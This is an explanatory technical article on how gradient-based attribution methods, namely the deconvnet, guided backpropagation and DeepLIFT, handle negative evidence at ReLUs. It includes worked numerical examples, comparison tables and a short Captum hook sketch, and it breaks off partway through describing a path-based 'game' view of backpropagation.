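# How attribution methods treat evidence against a prediction: ReLU gating in deconvolutional networks, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT

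## Attribution scores, ReLUs and the places where a minus sign can be lost

An attribution method scores each part of a single input to a trained neural network by how much it contributed to a chosen output. The parts may be pixels, words or the letters of a DNA sequence. Engineers use the scores to debug networks, and a doctor might use them to see which region of a scan led to a diagnosis. Some parts of an input push the output down, which makes them evidence against the prediction. Several well-known methods miss this evidence, mostly because of how they treat negative values at one small component of the network, the ReLU.

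### Attributions and negative contributions

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) considers a network that takes an input with N features and computes one output per class. The paper defines an attribution for a given class as a list of N numbers, one for each feature's contribution to that class's output. When the input is an image, these numbers can be arranged in its original shape to form an attribution map, which software usually draws as a heatmap with red for features that raise the output and blue for features that suppress it.

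In the linear formula y = 2a − 3b, with a = 4 and b = 1, a contributes +8 to the output and b contributes −3, for a total of 5. If b were 0, the output would be 8, so b's negative contribution is evidence against a high y. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) explain in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the sign of a coefficient in a linear model gives the direction of a feature's influence and its size gives the strength.

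An input's contribution depends on its value as well as its coefficient. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments whose total value in ten years is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. An extra dollar adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second. But an investor who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second gets $105,000 of the final capital from the first and only $10,000 from the second. The contribution and the coefficient can also differ in sign. If b were −1 in the formula above, its coefficient would still be −3, but its contribution would be +3.

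Real inputs contain negative evidence. Ancona and colleagues removed random sets of features from images and texts and compared the change in the output with the sum of the removed features' scores. On simple networks, signed scores tracked the change closely for at least some set sizes, and blanking out the negatively scored pixels of a handwritten digit raised the output. On Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, the gradient-based methods they tested predicted the sign of the change poorly. A negative score in a heatmap is therefore weaker evidence that a pixel counts against the prediction when the network is large.

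Attribution scores also depend on which output they explain. An image classifier typically ends in a softmax, which turns the class scores, called logits, into probabilities that sum to one. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits because a class's probability can rise merely through a fall in the other classes' scores. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which sets out DeepLIFT, also explains the logit, but for softmax networks it suggests subtracting from each contribution the mean of that input's contributions to all classes. This can turn a positive contribution negative. Suppose a patch of an image adds 2 to the logit for "cat" and 6 to the logit for "dog", and there are no other classes. After the subtraction, the patch scores −2 for "cat" and +2 for "dog"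 because it favours "dog" more.

### From the output back to the inputs

These networks consist of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds up the products and a constant, the bias, to get its pre-activation, z. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then outputs max(0, z), so a positive z passes unchanged and a negative z becomes zero. A ReLU is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise.

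Backpropagation computes how the output would respond to a small change in each input. It is the same procedure that adjusts the weights in training, except that here the weights stay fixed. It starts at the chosen output with the value 1 and works downwards:

- At a connection, it multiplies the value by the connection's weight.
- Where several connections lead back to the same unit, it adds their values.
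- At a ReLU, it multiplies by the slope of the function, which is 1 if the ReLU was on and 0 if it was off.

Ordinary backpropagation passes a signal backward from the output to the inputs. A negative signal at a hidden unit means that a higher value there would lower the output. At the inputs, the signal is the plain gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each input.

The multiplication by 0 or 1 at each ReLU acts as a forward gate, because it depends only on the forward pass. If s is the signal that reaches a ReLU from above, the plain gradient passes s down when z > 0. Simonyan and colleagues compared this rule with that of the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus had designed to visualise the features inside image networks. The two procedures match except at the ReLU, where the deconvnet uses a backward gate that passes s down when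 s > 0, regardless of z. Guided backpropagation, by Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues, uses both gates, so it passes s down only when z > 0 and s > 0.

Gradient × input multiplies the plain gradient by the input, feature by feature. For y = 2a − 3b with a = 4 and b = 1, the plain gradient is (2, −3) and gradient × input is (8, −3), which are the contributions worked out above.

### Contribution compared with what?

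Saying that b lowered the output by 3 means comparing the actual input with one where b is zero. The input used for comparison is called the reference, or baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that attribution needs a baseline because people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For image networks, the baseline is often a black image. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues used the background frequencies of the four letters. They also point out that gradient × input implicitly uses an input of all zeros as its reference. The plain gradient has no reference and describes only how the network behaves close to the actual input.

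The choice of reference can determine whether a feature counts for or against a prediction. With b = 1 and a reference of b = 0, the contribution of b to y = 2a − 3b is −3. With a reference of b = 2 it is +3, because b is now below its reference. The same happens in larger models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), reports an earlier finding by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee that, for one model and one input, a zero reference and a mean reference can give opposite signs for most features. Sarpong and Commey do not consider this an error, since the two references are used to answer different questions, but they hold that a study has to state which one it used.

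A reference also lets us check whether an attribution is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the output at the actual input minus the output at the reference. In the linear example, the scores 8 and −3 add up to 5, which is the correct total. A method that dropped the −3 would give a total of 8.

### Where the evidence disappears

A negative contribution can vanish at a ReLU that was off, at a backward gate, or when someone turns the scores into a picture.

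**An input that changes the output can get a score of 0 if a ReLU is off.** Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. Raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but at x = 2 the pre-activation is −1, so the ReLU is off and the gradient is 0. The same thing happens to evidence against a prediction in g(x) = ReLU(1 − x). Raising x from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient and gradient × input both give x a score of 0.

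An off ReLU thus hides evidence of either sign. This problem is usually called saturation, because the input has already had its full effect and a small further change does nothing. Comparing the input with a reference helps. Integrated gradients, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight path from the reference to the input and multiplies the average by the input minus the reference. For g, the gradient is −1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is −½ and the difference is 2, so x receives its full attribution of −1.

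A minus sign can also be lost at a ReLU during the backward pass. If each input of the linear example goes through its own ReLU, the function becomes y = 2·ReLU(a) − 3·ReLU(b). With a = 4 and b = 1 again, both ReLUs are on and the output is still 5. The backward signal reaching the second ReLU is −3. The plain gradient lets it through, so b scores −3. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation replace it with 0, so b gets the same score as an input with no connection to the output.

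The backward gate acts on the signal at each ReLU, not on the finished scores, so a guided backpropagation map can still contain negative values. In y = ReLU(2a − 3b), the signal at the only ReLU is +1, so it passes the backward gate, and the negative weight below the gate then gives b a score of −3. The gate can also remove evidence in favour of a prediction. In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 0.5, increasing x raises the output by reducing the term that the network subtracts. The signal at the ReLU is −1, so the backward gate blocks it and x scores 0.

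Papers disagree about whether the deconvnet has a forward gate. Sundararajan and colleagues describe it as passing a signal only through ReLUs that were on in the forward pass, which would be such a gate. The formula in Simonyan and colleagues doesn't include this condition. Shrikumar and colleagues, who give the more specific account, say explicitly that the sign of the ReLU's input in the forward pass has no effect.

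A minus sign can be lost when the scores are displayed. Simonyan and colleagues computed a signed gradient but plotted its absolute value, keeping only the largest magnitude among each pixel's colour channels. The resulting saliency map shows which pixels the output is sensitive to, but not whether increasing their values would raise or lower it. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison for this reason.

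Clipping the map at zero also removes negative values, and a display setting can be enough to do it. Captum, a library of attribution methods for the PyTorch framework, has a display option that keeps all values, only the positive ones, only the negative ones, or the absolute values. The *Visualizing Results* page in the documentation for Zennit, a similar library, describes a combination of colour-scale settings that clips everything below zero. These settings leave the scores themselves intact, so redrawing the map with other settings restores the minus signs.

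Some researchers clip negative values on purpose. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), a paper on interpreting vision models, compares variants of a method on an image that contains both a cat and a dog. One variant centres the contributions across classes and keeps the sign, so regions belonging to the competing animal can appear as counter-evidence. Another centres them and then sets negative values to zero. The clipped variant gave cleaner maps, concentrated on the target animal, and scored better on localisation and sparseness for two standard networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. Those measures are sensible for testing how well a map picks out the target object, but poor for testing how well it explains why the network nearly chose "dog" instead of "cat".

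Once a map has lost its negative values, a zero in it is ambiguous. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, assume that an input with a lower score than another may carry less information about the class, none, or information that contradicts it. Clipping gives the last two cases the same score of zero. Even without clipping, zero does not reliably mark irrelevant inputs, because many methods they tested gave scores above zero to inputs that had no bearing on the class.

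### DeepLIFT and the methods it criticises

The deconvnet and guided backpropagation zero out negative gradients, while DeepLIFT keeps negative signals. In the DeepLIFT paper, Shrikumar and colleagues criticize the other two methods because this means they "can fail to highlight inputs that contribute negatively to the output". The names are easy to mix up, since all three methods pass a modified signal backwards through the network and software offers them together. PyTorch's tutorial *Model Interpretability using Captum* lists Deconvolution, GuidedBackprop and DeepLift in a single sentence as algorithms with the same interface.

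In its basic form, DeepLIFT replaces the slope at a ReLU with a multiplier, which is the change in the ReLU's output from its reference value divided by the change in its input. This ratio always lies between 0 and 1, so it can shrink a signal, sometimes to zero, but it does not depend on the signal's sign. In the example with two ReLUs and a reference of zero, both multipliers are 1 and the scores are 8 and −3.

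The table shows what each method does with a signal s that reaches a ReLU with pre-activation z. The last two columns follow the survey by Sarpong and Commey.

| Method | What continues below the ReLU | Negative signals | Type of derivative | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | s if z > 0, otherwise 0 | Keeps them if the ReLU was on | First derivative | No |
| Gradient × input | Same as plain gradient | Keeps them if the ReLU was on | First derivative | Not in general |
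| Deconvnet | s if s > 0, otherwise 0 | Discards them | First derivative, rule-modified | No |
| Guided backpropagation | s if z > 0 and s > 0, otherwise 0 | Discards them | First derivative, rule-modified | No |
| DeepLIFT | s times the multiplier | Keeps them, scaled | Multipliers | Yes |

In their survey, Sarpong and Commey treat an attribution as a vector of signed contributions and check each method against nine formal properties, including completeness. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation fully satisfy none of the nine, and conditionally satisfy only continuity. DeepLIFT satisfies six, and a seventh conditionally. The survey also includes a reporting checklist on which authors state whether their maps are signed, absolute-valued or clipped. With that information, a reader can at least rule out the loss of minus signs when the map is displayed.

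DeepLIFT gets a conditional mark for implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues are stricter and count DeepLIFT among the methods that fail it. The chain rule, which lets backpropagation work layer by layer, holds for derivatives but not in general for the ratios of finite differences that DeepLIFT uses. DeepLIFT's scores, unlike plain gradients, can therefore depend on how a network computes its function.

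## Why the deconvnet and guided backpropagation discard negative signals

The backward gate comes from a method for inspecting single units inside an image network. Dropping negative values made sense for the method's designers, who wanted to see which pattern in an image had activated a unit. It made less sense when other researchers used the method's pictures to explain predictions.

### Before the backward gate

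The first deconvnets had no such gate. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, trained a model on unlabelled images to rebuild each image from a small number of active features, which could take either sign. Between layers, the model used a form of max-pooling that kept only the number with the largest absolute value in each small neighbourhood, so it would keep −0.9 over 0.7.

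The model recorded the position of each maximum in variables called switches, which it used to reconstruct the pixels from the features. Once the switches were fixed, the reconstruction was linear and had no ReLU, so negative values passed through unchanged.

Later work on these models required the features to be non-negative. Zeiler (2014) gives several reasons in his doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*. The visual world has "no notion of negative intensities or objects", and there is some biological evidence for non-negative representations in the brain. A new form of pooling used only positive weights and could not represent individual negative values. The constraint also improved the classification of handwritten digits. These reasons all concern the features themselves, such as a pen stroke that is present to some degree or absent. The model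 learned its features without class labels, so none of the reasons involves evidence for or against a class.

### The deconvnet step by step

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) put the deconvnet to a new use by attaching it to an ordinary image classifier to find out what the classifier's middle layers respond to. They had trained the classifier on 1.3 million labelled photographs. The deconvnet is not trained in this role and reuses the classifier's weights.

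Each convolutional layer of the classifier slides small grids of weights, called filters, over its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of values that shows how strongly the filter responds at each position. A ReLU follows, and in some layers max-pooling comes after that. The deconvnet reverses these operations:

1. Run an image through the classifier and record the switches.
2. Choose one activation, meaning the output of one unit, and set all the others in its layer to zero.
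3. Unpool: put each value back where its switch points and fill the other positions with zeros. If a pooling region held the values 1, 5, 0 and 3, the switch points to the second position, and a value of 2 on its way down goes there.
4. Rectify: apply a ReLU to the result.
5. Filter: apply the same weights in the other direction. If a lower unit fed a higher one through a weight w, the higher unit's value now goes back to the lower one multiplied by w. For a convolutional filter, this amounts to flipping the filter vertically and horizontally.
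6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer down to the pixels, leaving out step 3 where there was no pooling.

Step 4 is the backward gate. Zeiler and Fergus justify it by arguing that the classifier's ReLUs ensure its feature maps are always positive, so a valid reconstruction of a feature map should be positive too.

This argument is sound if the value passed backward is an estimate of an activation, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, but it fails if the value is a derivative, which can be negative.

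No ReLU follows the last filtering step, so the finished picture can contain negative pixel values. These make sense in a reconstruction because Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from every image, which makes any pixel value below the average negative.

The deconvnet's pictures served Zeiler and Fergus's purpose well without negative evidence. For each feature map, they took the nine strongest activations and projected each one down to pixels. One map in the fifth layer responded to nine image patches that seemed to have little in common, and the projections showed that it was responding to the grass in the background. The pictures also showed weaknesses in the first two layers of an earlier network. Zeiler and Fergus then shrank the first-layer filters from 11 to 7 pixels across and moved them in steps of 2 pixels instead of 4, and classification improved.

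To study the classifier's output, Zeiler and Fergus instead moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply. This test keeps the sign of the evidence, because if covering a region raises the probability, that region counted against the class. The test also showed that what excites a strong feature can differ from what supports the prediction. In another photograph, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer picked out people's faces, but the classifier was sensitive to the dog, because it draws on many feature maps at once.

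### One difference from backpropagation

Simonyan and colleagues compared the deconvnet with backpropagation one type of layer at a time. At a convolution, both use the flipped filter. At a max-pooling layer, both send the value to the unit that held the maximum, since no other unit in the region affected the result. The two methods differ only at the ReLU, where Simonyan and colleagues call their rules "slightly different".

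The deconvnet differs from backpropagation in two smaller ways. It starts from the value of the chosen activation instead of from 1, which only multiplies the whole picture by a positive constant. It also skips any layers that normalise contrast on the way back to the input. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this in *Salient deconvolutional networks* and found that skipping those layers had little effect on the pictures.

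In the formulas below, s is again the signal from above and z the pre-activation. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The signal that continues below the ReLU is:

- **Plain gradient:** s · 1[z > 0]
- **Deconvnet:** s · 1[s > 0], which is the same as max(0, s)
- **Guided backpropagation:** s · 1[z > 0] · 1[s > 0]

The formulas give these results in the four possible cases:

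| Method | ReLU on, s positive | ReLU on, s negative | ReLU off, s positive | ReLU off, s negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | s | s | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | s | 0 | s | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | s | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The deconvnet removes negative values from the gradient. It also passes positive signals through ReLUs that were off, although those units added nothing to the output for the input image.

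The deconvnet's rule does not contain z, so it does not depend on the image. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, point out that the switches are the only image-specific information the deconvnet uses, apart from its starting value. They also see an advantage in the rule, because max(0, s) changes continuously with s, while the gradient's gate jumps between 0 and 1 when z crosses zero. In their view, the jumps make the gradient favour small local details, and a rule without jumps can better capture features of a whole object. Guided backpropagation keeps the gradient's gate and its jumps, so this advantage cannot explain why its pictures are so clear.

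### A network without max-pooling

Guided backpropagation appeared a year after the deconvnet, in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), a paper mainly about network design. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested whether image classifiers need max-pooling by replacing it with convolutions that move two pixels at a time. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their best network of this kind had an error rate of 9.08%, against 9.74% for the version with pooling. A larger network without pooling came within half a percentage point of a well-known ImageNet classifier with six times as many parameters.

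A network without max-pooling has no switches, so the deconvnet produces the same picture of a unit for every image, apart from its overall strength. Springenberg and colleagues found this useful for the lowest three layers, where the picture showed the general pattern that each filter had learned. For higher layers, it showed no sharp, recognisable structure. They explain that a unit high in the network responds to many inputs that look quite different, so no single pattern can represent them all. A useful picture of such a unit has to show what activated it in one particular image.

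The forward gate depends on which ReLUs the image turned on, so it supplies the link to the image that the deconvnet's backward gate lacks. Springenberg and colleagues therefore combined the two gates. They write that the combination "prevents backward flow of negative gradients", which belong to neurons that decrease the activation of the unit they want to visualise.

The argument for discarding negative signals has to come from the aim of the two methods, which is to show the part of an image that most activates a given unit. A neuron that lowers the unit's activation is not part of what activates it. But the gate removes too much for this aim. An input can also help to activate a unit by silencing a neuron that would have lowered its activation, as in 1 − ReLU(1 − x), and the backward gate blocks this contribution too. Springenberg and colleagues say that neither their method, guided backpropagation,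 nor the deconvnet computes a true gradient.

"Striving for Simplicity: The All Convolutional Net" compared guided backpropagation with the deconvnet on a network trained without pooling, adding max-pooling after training to give the deconvnet switches. Guided backpropagation gave equally good pictures with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Because the lack of pooling during training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, the paper repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling, and guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures.

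Springenberg and colleagues judged these pictures by eye, and a clean picture can still be a poor guide to what the network used. Mahendran and Vedaldi offer a numerical test of one related ability, finding the main object in a photograph. They fed the pictures to a program that separates objects from their background and measured the overlap with the true outlines in 4,276 images. With the network AlexNet, the results were:

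| Source of the map | Mean overlap with the true outline |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 57.1% |
| Guided backpropagation rule | 55.6% |
| Deconvnet | 48.3% |
| Fixed blob, the same for every image | 46.3% |

The guided rule's pictures were much sharper than the plain gradient's but did not locate objects any better. This may be partly because the program, according to Mahendran and Vedaldi, seems to work better with diffuse maps. The deconvnet did only slightly better than a blob that does not depend on the image.

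### The case for showing only what excites a unit

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, provide the best defence of the original aim, although they criticise both methods. They distinguish three things that a picture of a network can show:

- the function, or how the output responds to changes in the input
- the signal, or the part of the input that caused the activation
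- the attribution, or how much each part of that signal contributed to the output

They place the deconvnet and guided backpropagation under "signal". (Their signal is a pattern in the input, and has nothing to do with the backward signal.)

Their main example is a linear model with two inputs. The first input contains a quantity y that the model should recover, plus a disturbance. The second contains only the disturbance. The model can recover y by subtracting the second input from the first. If y is 0.5 and the disturbance is 2, the inputs are 2.5 and 2, and the output is 0.5.

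The second input by itself contains no information about y, and the model subtracts it only to cancel the disturbance. Gradient × input nevertheless gives the two inputs scores of 2.5 and −2, which makes the second look like strong evidence against a high output. The model has detected the pattern (0.5, 0), and anyone who wants to see that pattern has a good reason to leave out the −2.

If many negative weights in a deep network cancel disturbances in this way, a picture that includes them will be cluttered. Kindermans and colleagues found some evidence of such cancelling. They compared the weights of each unit in the image classifier VGG16 with a direction estimated from data. The estimated direction captured more of the information in the unit's input than the weights did, as one would expect if the weights serve largely to cancel disturbances.

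The same example also counts against the two methods. A linear model has no ReLUs, so the backward gate never operates and both methods return the plain gradient, (1, −1), which is the function rather than the pattern. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the pattern has to be learned from data, and they propose PatternNet to do this. A backward gate removes negative signals whether they cancel a disturbance or reflect a real reason for a lower output.

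The pictures also may not describe the chosen unit at all. Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the image fixed and started the backward pass from the most active unit, then another unit chosen at random, then a random positive mixture of all units. The pictures hardly changed, especially when they started from deep layers. They depended mostly on the switches and forward gates, which come from the image. The plain gradient had the same weakness, so the backward gate cannot be its only cause. However, the pictures showed the edges in the image only when the backward gate was present, while the switches made them only slightly clearer.

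### From units to predictions

A backward pass can start from any unit, including the one that holds a class's logit. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues computed the plain gradient from that unit. Springenberg and colleagues included guided backpropagation pictures from the last layer before the softmax and said they showed "descriptive image regions". Zeiler and Fergus had also suggested that their projections implicitly show which parts of an image are discriminative, because the classifier had learned to tell classes apart.

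Negative signals matter more when the chosen unit stands for a class. Suppose a hidden unit responds to whiskers and lowers the logit for "dog". The whiskers aren't needed to show what a dog looks like to the network, but they are needed to explain why the network was unsure about "dog".

By 2015, Samek and colleagues were treating the deconvnet as a way to explain classifications. They compared its heatmaps with those from the gradient and from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the pixels and keeps both positive and negative evidence. They objected that the deconvnet discards negative evidence. It also does not normalise the signal from layer to layer, so a few large values can dominate the map. As a result, no formula connects the heatmap's scores to the class score.

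Samek and four colleagues, all of whom had helped develop LRP, tested the heatmaps by altering regions of each image in the order the heatmap gave. LRP did best on three large image collections. The tests did not isolate the effect of the backward gate, because the researchers used a norm to combine the deconvnet's colour channels into one score per pixel. A norm is never negative, so this step removed any minus signs that had survived the backward pass.

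A year later, the language of contributions was in general use. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) grouped the deconvnet, backpropagation, guided backpropagation and LRP together as methods that calculate how much each pixel contributes to an activation. They describe guided backpropagation as masking out every unit with a negative activation in the forward pass or a negative "contribution value" in the backward pass. They recommend their software for analysing why a network fails on certain examples. Evidence against the correct class can cause such failures, and a method that masks out negative values in the backward pass may well hide that evidence.

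The DeepLIFT paper's criticism that these methods can miss inputs with negative contributions concerns this later use. It is much weaker when the picture is meant only to show what excites a unit.

### The two methods in code

Captum offers both methods as attribution methods, and its instructions say that the user should normally choose a class as the output to explain. One shared piece of code does the work for both. It attaches a small function, called a hook, to every ReLU in the network. During the backward pass, PyTorch gives the hook two values. The first, `grad_output`, is the signal s from above. The second, `grad_input`, is what the ReLU's ordinary derivative would pass on, s · 1[z > 0]. In simplified form, the hook is:

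```python
def hook(relu_layer, grad_input, grad_output):
    signal = grad_output if deconvnet else grad_input
    return relu(signal)
```

The hook returns max(0, s) for the deconvnet. For guided backpropagation, it applies the same ReLU to a signal that has already passed the forward gate. A true-or-false setting selects the method, and PyTorch's normal backpropagation handles everything else, including convolutions and max-pooling. Without the call to `relu`, the guided version would return the plain gradient.

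On the disputed question of whether the deconvnet has a forward gate, Captum follows the formula in Simonyan and colleagues and leaves it out.

The hooks attach only to ReLUs defined as separate layers. A model can also call PyTorch's ReLU function directly, and Captum's documentation warns that its override does not work properly in that case. If a model uses only the function, both methods return the plain gradient, with its negative signals intact, but the result is still labeled deconvolution or guided backpropagation.

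## A four-input network computed by hand under each rule

A network with four inputs is small enough to show exactly which scores each gate changes. Each input feeds one hidden unit, and the output combines the four units:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂)
- h₃ = ReLU(1 − x₃)
- h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − 1)
- y = 2h₁ − 3h₂ − h₃ + h₄

For the input (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5), the hidden units output 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, so y = 2 − 3 − 0.5 + 0 = −1.5. The fourth ReLU is off because its pre-activation is −0.5.

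The effect of each input is easy to find without any attribution method, by setting it to zero and leaving the other three alone:

- Without x₁, y falls from −1.5 to −3.5, so x₁ contributes +2.
- Without x₂, y rises to 1.5, so x₂ contributes −3.
- Without x₃, y falls to −2, so x₃ contributes +0.5.
- Without x₄, y stays at −1.5, so x₄ contributes nothing.

Any explanation of why the output is negative should therefore start with x₂.

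### The backward pass

All the methods here start with the value 1 at the output and multiply it by the output weights, which gives signals of 2, −3, −1 and 1 at the four hidden units. Each method then applies its gates and multiplies whatever passes through by the first-layer weights (1, 1, −1 and 1).

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) describes the three methods with a single formula in which each gate can be present or absent. The table follows this scheme and adds the case with neither gate, which is equivalent to removing the ReLUs from the backward pass.

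| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal at the hidden unit | 2 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| Pre-activation | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weight below the unit | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Score with neither gate** | 2 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Plain gradient** (forward gate) | 2 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Deconvnet** (backward gate) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Guided backpropagation** (both gates) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forward gate changes only the score of x₄, and the backward gate changes only those of x₂ and x₃. Multiplying the plain gradient by the input gives (2, −3, 0.5, 0), which matches the contributions found by setting inputs to zero. DeepLIFT with a reference of zero gives the same four scores.

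### The strongest evidence disappears

Guided backpropagation gives x₂ a score of 0, although x₂ has the largest effect on the output. Its map shows one input raising the output and none lowering it, even though the output is −1.5. If x₂'s output weight were −300 instead of −3, the output would be −298.5, but the guided map would still be (2, 0, 0, 0).

Sundararajan and colleagues published a similar example, f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). With x₁ = 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. But the signal passed back to ReLU(x₂) is never positive, so the deconvnet and guided backpropagation give x₂ a score of 0 for every input. This violates a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity, which says that a feature must get a non-zero score if an input and its baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs.

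The outer ReLU in this example is on at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and the plain gradient there is (1, −1). The loss of negative evidence therefore comes entirely from the backward gate, not from saturation.

### Evidence in favour disappears too

The third input contributes positively, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation give it 0 as well. Like x in the earlier example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), it raises the output by reducing a hidden unit that lowers the output. In the plain gradient, the signal is −1 at the hidden unit, and the first-layer weight of −1 turns it into +1 at the input. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation apply their backward gate between these two steps, while the signal is still negative, so they set it to 0.

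The sign of the signal at a hidden unit shows whether the unit raises or lowers the output. An input's effect on the output can have the opposite sign, because the weights below the unit can reverse it. Suppose an image classifier has a unit that responds to dark ground and lowers the logit for "ski slope". White pixels silence this unit and so raise the logit, but the backward gate stops the signal at the unit, so the white pixels get no credit.

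Shrikumar and colleagues point out the same effect in the network they use to illustrate saturation. Its inputs raise the output by reducing the activation of a hidden unit with a negative weight. Because the signal at that unit is negative, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation assign the inputs zero importance.

The sign at a hidden unit can also depend on how someone chose to build the network. Any number x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so these two networks compute the same function:

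- y = −3x, with a direct connection from x to the output
- y = −3·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x), with two hidden units

At x = 1 the plain gradient is −3 for both networks. Guided backpropagation also gives −3 for the direct connection, which has no gate. In the second network it gives 0, because the backward gate blocks the signal at the first unit and the forward gate blocks it at the second. Guided backpropagation therefore lacks implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues find that DeepLIFT also lacks.

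### Credit for a unit that was off

The deconvnet gives x₄ a score of 1, half the score of x₁. But x₄ has no effect on this output, and would have none until it rose above 1. The score reflects what the fourth unit would do if it were on. The deconvnet produces the same map of this network, (2, 0, 0, 1), for every input.

Errors of this kind can build up over many layers, since each layer can add signals from units that were off. An experiment by Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, is consistent with this. They trained a network to answer questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" about computer-generated scenes, and measured how much of each map's total fell on the object the question was about.

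Applying the deconvnet's rule at every ReLU gave an accuracy near zero. Restricting the rule to the convolutional layers, and using the ordinary gradient in the layers above, raised the accuracy by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guided backpropagation, which has a forward gate wherever its rule applies, was instead about 0.10 more accurate with its rule at every ReLU than with the rule restricted to the convolutional layers.

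In its better version, guided backpropagation placed an average of 58% of its map on the right object, compared with 49% for the plain gradient. This result is compatible with the hand calculation because Arras and colleagues converted every map to positive values before scoring it, so their test measured where the scores fell, not whether their signs were right.

### Negative values that survive

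A guided backpropagation map can still contain negative numbers, as with ReLU(2a − 3b) earlier. For y = ReLU(a − b) with a = 2 and b = 1, the plain gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation all give (1, −1).

The −3 on x₂'s path in the four-input network lies above a ReLU, where the backward gate can act on it, whereas the −1 in ReLU(a − b) lies below the last ReLU.

This holds for networks of any depth. After the backward signal passes the lowest layer of ReLUs, each first-layer unit's signal is zero or positive. The map is the sum of the units' weight vectors, each multiplied by its unit's signal, so a unit whose total signal was negative before the ReLU adds nothing. Kindermans and colleagues similarly describe the maps as a superposition of the directions that the methods assume each neuron detects. A first-layer filter that detects edges usually has positive weights on one side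 and negative weights on the other, so both signs appear in the map.

Blue patches in a guided map come only from negative weights into first-layer units with a positive signal, though a user could easily take them for the evidence against the class. Such a weight may reflect real counter-evidence, or it may cancel a disturbance, as the −1 does in the linear example by Kindermans and colleagues, which also has weights of 1 and −1.

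The signs that remain can also be wrong. In the four-input network, every input has its own hidden unit, so the worst the backward gate can do is turn a score into zero. When an input feeds several units, the gate can reverse the sign of its score. A simple case is

y = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x),

which is the same as −ReLU(x). At x = 1 the plain gradient is −1. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation let the 2 through and block the −3, so they give x a score of +2, although raising x lowers the output. Pixels in a convolutional network feed many units, because the first layer applies many filters to the same patch of the image.

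### Adding up paths

For larger networks, it helps to think of the gradient as a sum over paths. A path runs from an input to the output through one unit in each layer. Ancona and colleagues write the derivative as a sum over all such paths, where each path contributes the product of its weights and of the slopes at its nonlinear units. A ReLU's slope is 1 or 0, so in a ReLU network the plain gradient is:

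**the sum, over all paths on which every ReLU is on, of the product of the weights.**

The four-input network has one path per input. The products are 2 × 1 = 2 for x₁, −3 × 1 = −3 for x₂ and −1 × −1 = 1 for x₃. The path from x₄ is inactive and contributes 0.

A path's product is positive if the path contains an even number of negative weights and negative if the number is odd. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) uses this rule to split the contributions to each unit into two non-negative totals, one for positive paths and one for negative paths. It describes the backward pass as a game between two players:

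1. Play starts at the output and moves down one connection at a time, choosing among connections in proportion to the absolute size of their weights. If a unit has incoming weights of 7, 2 and −1, the probabilities are 7/10, 2/10 and 1/10.
2. A negative weight passes the turn to the other player.
3. At a ReLU that is off, the player whose turn it is does best to stop, which ends the game.

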